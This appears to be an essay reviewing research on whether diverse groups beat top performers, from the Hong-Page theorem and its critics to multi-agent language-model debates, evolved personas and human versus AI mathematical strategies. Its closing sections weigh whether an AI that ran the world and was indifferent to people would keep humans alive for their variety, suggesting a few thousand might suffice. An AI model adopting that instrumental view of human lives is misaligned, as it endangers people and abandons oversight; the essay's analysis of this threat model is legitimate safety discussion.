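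Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated agents searching for the highest of 2,000 points on a circle. Each point had a random value between 0 and 100. An agent was an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, such as 1, 4 and 11, which made 1,320 agents possible. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led higher. In a group, each agent started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no member could improve on the result.

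Hong and Page compared groups of the agents that scored highest individually with groups of agents chosen at random. In a typical run, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 alone and ten random agents averaged 85.6, but the random agents did better when working together. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

| Group | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
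| Twenty agents, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten agents, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best agents did worse as a group because they tended to use the same steps. Suppose an agent with steps of 1, 4 and 11 gets stuck at a point worth 88. A partner with steps of 1, 4 and 12 tries only one new point from there, which has a 12% chance of being higher. A partner with steps of 2, 7 and 9 tries three new points, and the chance that at least one is higher is 1 − 0.88³, or 32%.

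Hong and Page then proved a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. It has four conditions:

- Every agent is competent, so it never ends with a worse solution than it started with.
- The problem is hard enough that no agent always finds the best solution.
- The agents are diverse, so that wherever one gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

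Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger random pool.

### Thompson's objections

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objects that the theorem does little more than restate its conditions. She illustrates this with a die whose faces stand for six agents, of which agent 1 is the best. A group of fifty chosen by throwing the die will almost certainly include every agent. A pool of ten thousand chosen the same way will contain far more than fifty copies of agent 1, so the best fifty agents in that pool will all be copies of agent 1.

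Copies of agent 1 all get stuck in the same places, so fifty of them do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares all six agents working together with agent 1 working alone. Its conditions already guarantee that the six will find the best solution and that agent 1 sometimes won't. Employers can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

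Thompson also found that the proof can fail when two solutions have the same value, although an extra condition fixes this. The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, because every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point if the highest is too far away to reach in one step.

The simulation therefore has to be judged on its own, and Thompson attributes its result to randomness, which often improves algorithms. To test this, Thompson assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

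### Diversity or randomness

Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original explanation and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two agents' steps position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though both agents use the same steps. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, tested the explanation by assembling groups, without random selection, that covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups significantly outperformed random ones.

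This answers Thompson's point about randomness. A group benefits when a member brings methods that the others lack. A poor measure of diversity can miss that benefit, as can a poor descriptor in a quality-diversity search.

However, a diverse group doesn't always beat a group of the best performers. On Hong and Page's random circle, a high score is mostly luck, because an agent that does well on one circle may do badly on the next. Grim and colleagues made the problem smoother by setting random values only at some points and joining them with straight lines. Good agents then tended to do well on other circles of the same kind, which is closer to real expertise. Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, the best performers slightly beat the random group. Allowing longer steps, and so a wider range of methods, could restore the random group's advantage.

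Researchers still disagree about how much the model shows. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but sees value in the discussion of randomisation. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) renews the mathematical criticism. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from a replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have dismissed the theorem's relevance to democracy too quickly.

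### Applying the theorem to AI

Thompson's objection about copies has less force for AI because a developer can run a thousand copies of its best model. Those copies will tend to fail on the same questions, so another copy adds little. A weaker model that fails on different questions may add more.

Other conditions are harder to meet. When one agent is stuck, another must be able to improve on its solution, which is impossible if every model shares a misconception. The agents must also be able to recognise a better solution. Hong and Page's agents can evaluate any solution correctly, but a language model often can't tell which of two answers is right. On the Colombian law questions, for instance, a majority vote did worse than the best single model even though some model nearly always had the right answer. The theorem is therefore a better guide to tasks with a reliable check, such as computer-verified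 proofs, than to legal advice or forecasting.

### Debate among small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether variety improves debates between language models. The experiments used 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion weights. In a typical debate, three agents answered a question, then read one another's answers and could revise their own, for three rounds in all. A majority vote then settled the answer. Such a debate produces nine answers, so the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

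| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate beat a single answer on most tasks, but it did no better than voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because the agents had to read one another's answers. Varying the temperature among the independent answers made no significant difference.

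The personas were deliberately extreme, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, the researchers chose the three personas whose descriptions were furthest apart in that model's embeddings. Sets of three near-identical personas lowered accuracy even more, by 7.3 percentage points on the common-sense questions compared with an ordinary debate. So playing any role seems to make small models less accurate, and variety among the roles seems to recover part of the loss. The loss was smaller for more capable models.

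More varied personas did not make the agents disagree more often in the first round, even though the personas' embeddings differed greatly. But Deng's team found that personas greatly widened the range of product ideas, so personas may help only on tasks with many good answers.

Ferreira and colleagues also assembled 80 teams of three different models. These teams were right 88.4% of the time after a debate, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models was right 89.4% of the time. Teams of strong models did best and teams of weak models did worst. Once the researchers accounted for the members' strength, adding model families gave no further benefit.

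The mixed-team result is stronger evidence against debate than against variety, because the vote also draws on different models. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams corrected it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member's single answer by at least 10 percentage points, and voting did this more often than debate. But nine answers have an advantage over one even when they all come from the same model, so only part of that gain can come from mixing models.

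The study used 100 problems with definite answers for each of these tasks. Ferreira and colleagues note that larger models might handle personas better and that tasks that reward novelty might benefit more from variety.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

Developers often divide a task among several copies of one model. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) assigned three roles to a model with 7 billion weights. A planner set intermediate goals, an executor chose each action, and a critic stepped in when progress stalled. An evolutionary search rewrote the prompts for these roles but left the model's weights unchanged. For comparison, another search improved the prompt of an executor working alone, with the same total number of calls to the model.

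The team succeeded on 76.9% of 134 simulated household tasks and the single agent on 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that the single agent solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. In an online shopping simulation, the team scored lower than the single agent, though again not significantly.

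The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. This fits Singer and Garzino Demo's doubts about self-criticism, since all three roles shared weights. But the experiment didn't test a different model as the critic, and 134 tasks are too few to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points.

### Evolving a population of personas

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, tried to reproduce the range of human attitudes with a single model. They used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that writes personas. The program receives a setting, such as people who order food through an app, and usually two or three traits to vary, such as diet and budget. It then writes descriptions of 25 people. The language model Gemma 3 27B plays each person and answers a questionnaire on a five-point scale, and averaging the answers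 gives that person's position on each trait.

The search scored each program on six measures of diversity:

- how much of the space of possible answers the personas covered
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contained them all
- the average distance between personas
- the distance between the two closest personas
- the size of the largest empty region
- how far the personas departed from an even spread

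The researchers developed the program on 40 questionnaires and tested it on ten others. Its personas covered 82% of the space, compared with 73% for a dataset of personas based on US population statistics and 65% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had revised to increase diversity. The researchers also gave 100 of the evolved personas a standard personality test that 1,000 real people had taken. The evolved personas spanned 62.9% of the human range, compared with 51.5% for the dataset and 54.1% for the program Claude revised, and 98% of the evolved personas fell within the human range.

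The program is therefore good at producing varied questionnaire answers, although its personas missed more than a third of the human range on a test of just five traits. Its personas also varied more than those from simpler methods in how they reacted after a distracted driver badly damaged their car. Some of the evolved personas lost their temper, while those from the simpler methods stayed polite.

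However, the same model answers for every persona. Gemma predicts which box a reckless person would tick using the same weights and knowledge it uses for a cautious person. When the researchers replaced Gemma with a Qwen model, coverage was almost unchanged at 0.81, so most of the variety probably comes from the descriptions. That variety is enough for the researchers' purpose of simulating people for social research and product testing. But they did not check whether the personas fail on different problems, so the results don't show that the personas think differently.

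### Human and AI strategies on 80 problems

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared the methods that people and models used on 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. They collected the solutions that people had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving and grouped them by the decisive step in the reasoning, ignoring differences in algebra or explanation.

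One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy is to count separately the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. A quicker one is to notice that every tower of eight becomes exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes when the child adds the leftover cube on top. The answer is then 9! ÷ (2! × 3! × 4!), which is also 1,260.

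The researchers asked four leading models to solve each problem in as many different ways as they could. Two language models then classified the solutions, and people settled the cases where the two classifications differed.

| Source | Distinct correct strategies | Strategies also in the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 217 | 217 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 |
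| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 |
| All four models | 225 | 175 |

No single model matched the human record, even though each solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for one solution. The models did worst in geometry, where the four together missed 15 of the 53 human strategies. But across all the problems, the four together found slightly more strategies than the human record contains, including 50 that are not in it.

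The comparison favours the humans in some ways, because their total pools the work of a whole online community, while each model had only one attempt per problem. When the researchers ran the models twice more on 20 of the problems, the number of strategies found rose from 144 to 177. Even then, the best model had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

Other features of the comparison favour the models. The solutions were on a public website, so the models may have learned some of the 175 shared strategies from people. The 50 additional strategies are better evidence that models can contribute strategies of their own, although mathematicians who never posted on the site may already know them.

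### Usefulness as a reason to protect humans

An AI with almost any goal benefits from finding good solutions and catching its own mistakes, so the instrumental argument for protecting humans doesn't require the AI to care about them.

Hong and Page point out that a person's value to a group depends on what the other members can already do. Someone with mediocre test scores may be valuable for having an unusual approach, but that value disappears if another member has the same approach. On the 80 competition problems, people found 217 strategies, and the models together missed only 42 of them. If a fifth model found 30 of those 42, the human record would add only 12. Engineered variety would undermine the instrumental argument if it left humans with too little to add to justify the resources they use, even if it didn't reproduce human variety in full.

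Singer and Garzino Demo give the best reason to expect that engineered variety can stand in for human variety. They argue that groups explore more widely, avoid settling on an answer too early, and can pursue cautious and daring ideas at the same time. They write, "Nothing in these mechanisms depends on specifically human features." They add that varied groups of people suffer from misunderstanding and personal conflict, while differences in architecture or training don't cause these problems between AIs. They also suggest keeping some groups of AIs apart so that a cautious manager can't suppress a strange idea before anyone has developed it.

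Existing methods are still far from this, partly because training a large population of models with different priors is expensive. But an AI that ran the world could spend far more than today's developers, and it could train such a population if variety were valuable enough.

The argument might not protect many people even if nothing could replace human variety. Suppose the errors of any two human forecasters have a correlation of 0.1, the low end of the range that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites. By the formula for averaging correlated answers, 1,000 people would be worth 9.9 independent forecasters, and eight billion would be worth 10. This calculation understates the value of large populations because it ignores the rare person with an idea that nobody else would have had. But an AI that valued people only for their ideas would still have no reason to protect those whose ideas it didn't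 expect to need, or to treat the others well.

### Moral reasons

The moral reasons for protecting people are that they can suffer, they have plans and attachments, and their lives matter to them. These reasons hold whether or not engineered variety can stand in for human variety. If two sisters gave the same answer to every question, neither would have a weaker claim to life because the other existed. Likewise, others ought to treat people the same way even if software replaced human insight and changed what people were useful for, as machines that replace human labour do.

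However, moral reasons influence only an agent that cares about them. The instrumental argument is attractive because it is supposed to work even on an AI indifferent to human welfare. If that argument fails, people's safety depends more on giving AIs good values or keeping control of them.

### Variety from separate lives

Defenders of the instrumental argument can reply that human variety is more than a set of traits a designer could list, because it comes from billions of people who live in different places, know different things and have different things to lose. A nurse may notice that a new drug confuses elderly patients before anyone has written about it. A parent whose child has a rare disease may pursue an unlikely treatment for twenty years, long after an AI that assigned effort by expected benefit would have stopped.

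A search keeps only the differences its descriptors capture, but nobody has to decide in advance which human differences to keep. This may be why people in the Picbreeder experiments found routes that models did not.

But AIs could also have separate histories. A developer could put ten thousand agents in different hospitals, farms and laboratories, reward them for different things, and for ten years prevent them from sharing what they learned. Their differences wouldn't need descriptors either. Developers usually have good reason to combine what their agents learn, as Yan's team did, but an AI seeking variety could keep that learning separate. Sensors could pick up much of what the nurse noticed.

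Some of what people know best is useful mainly to those who care about people. For example, residents know better than anyone what their neighbourhood needs, but an AI with no interest in serving them would have little use for that knowledge.

The argument from uncertainty is the more durable part of the reply. Nobody could reverse human extinction, and an AI could not use any existing test to determine whether its own population covered everything people might have contributed. Yang and colleagues could identify the 42 strategies that the models missed only because people had already written them down. An AI that valued variety would therefore have some reason to keep humans alive while it remained unsure. That reason would weaken as its tests improved, though, and keeping a few thousand people might be enough to satisfy it.
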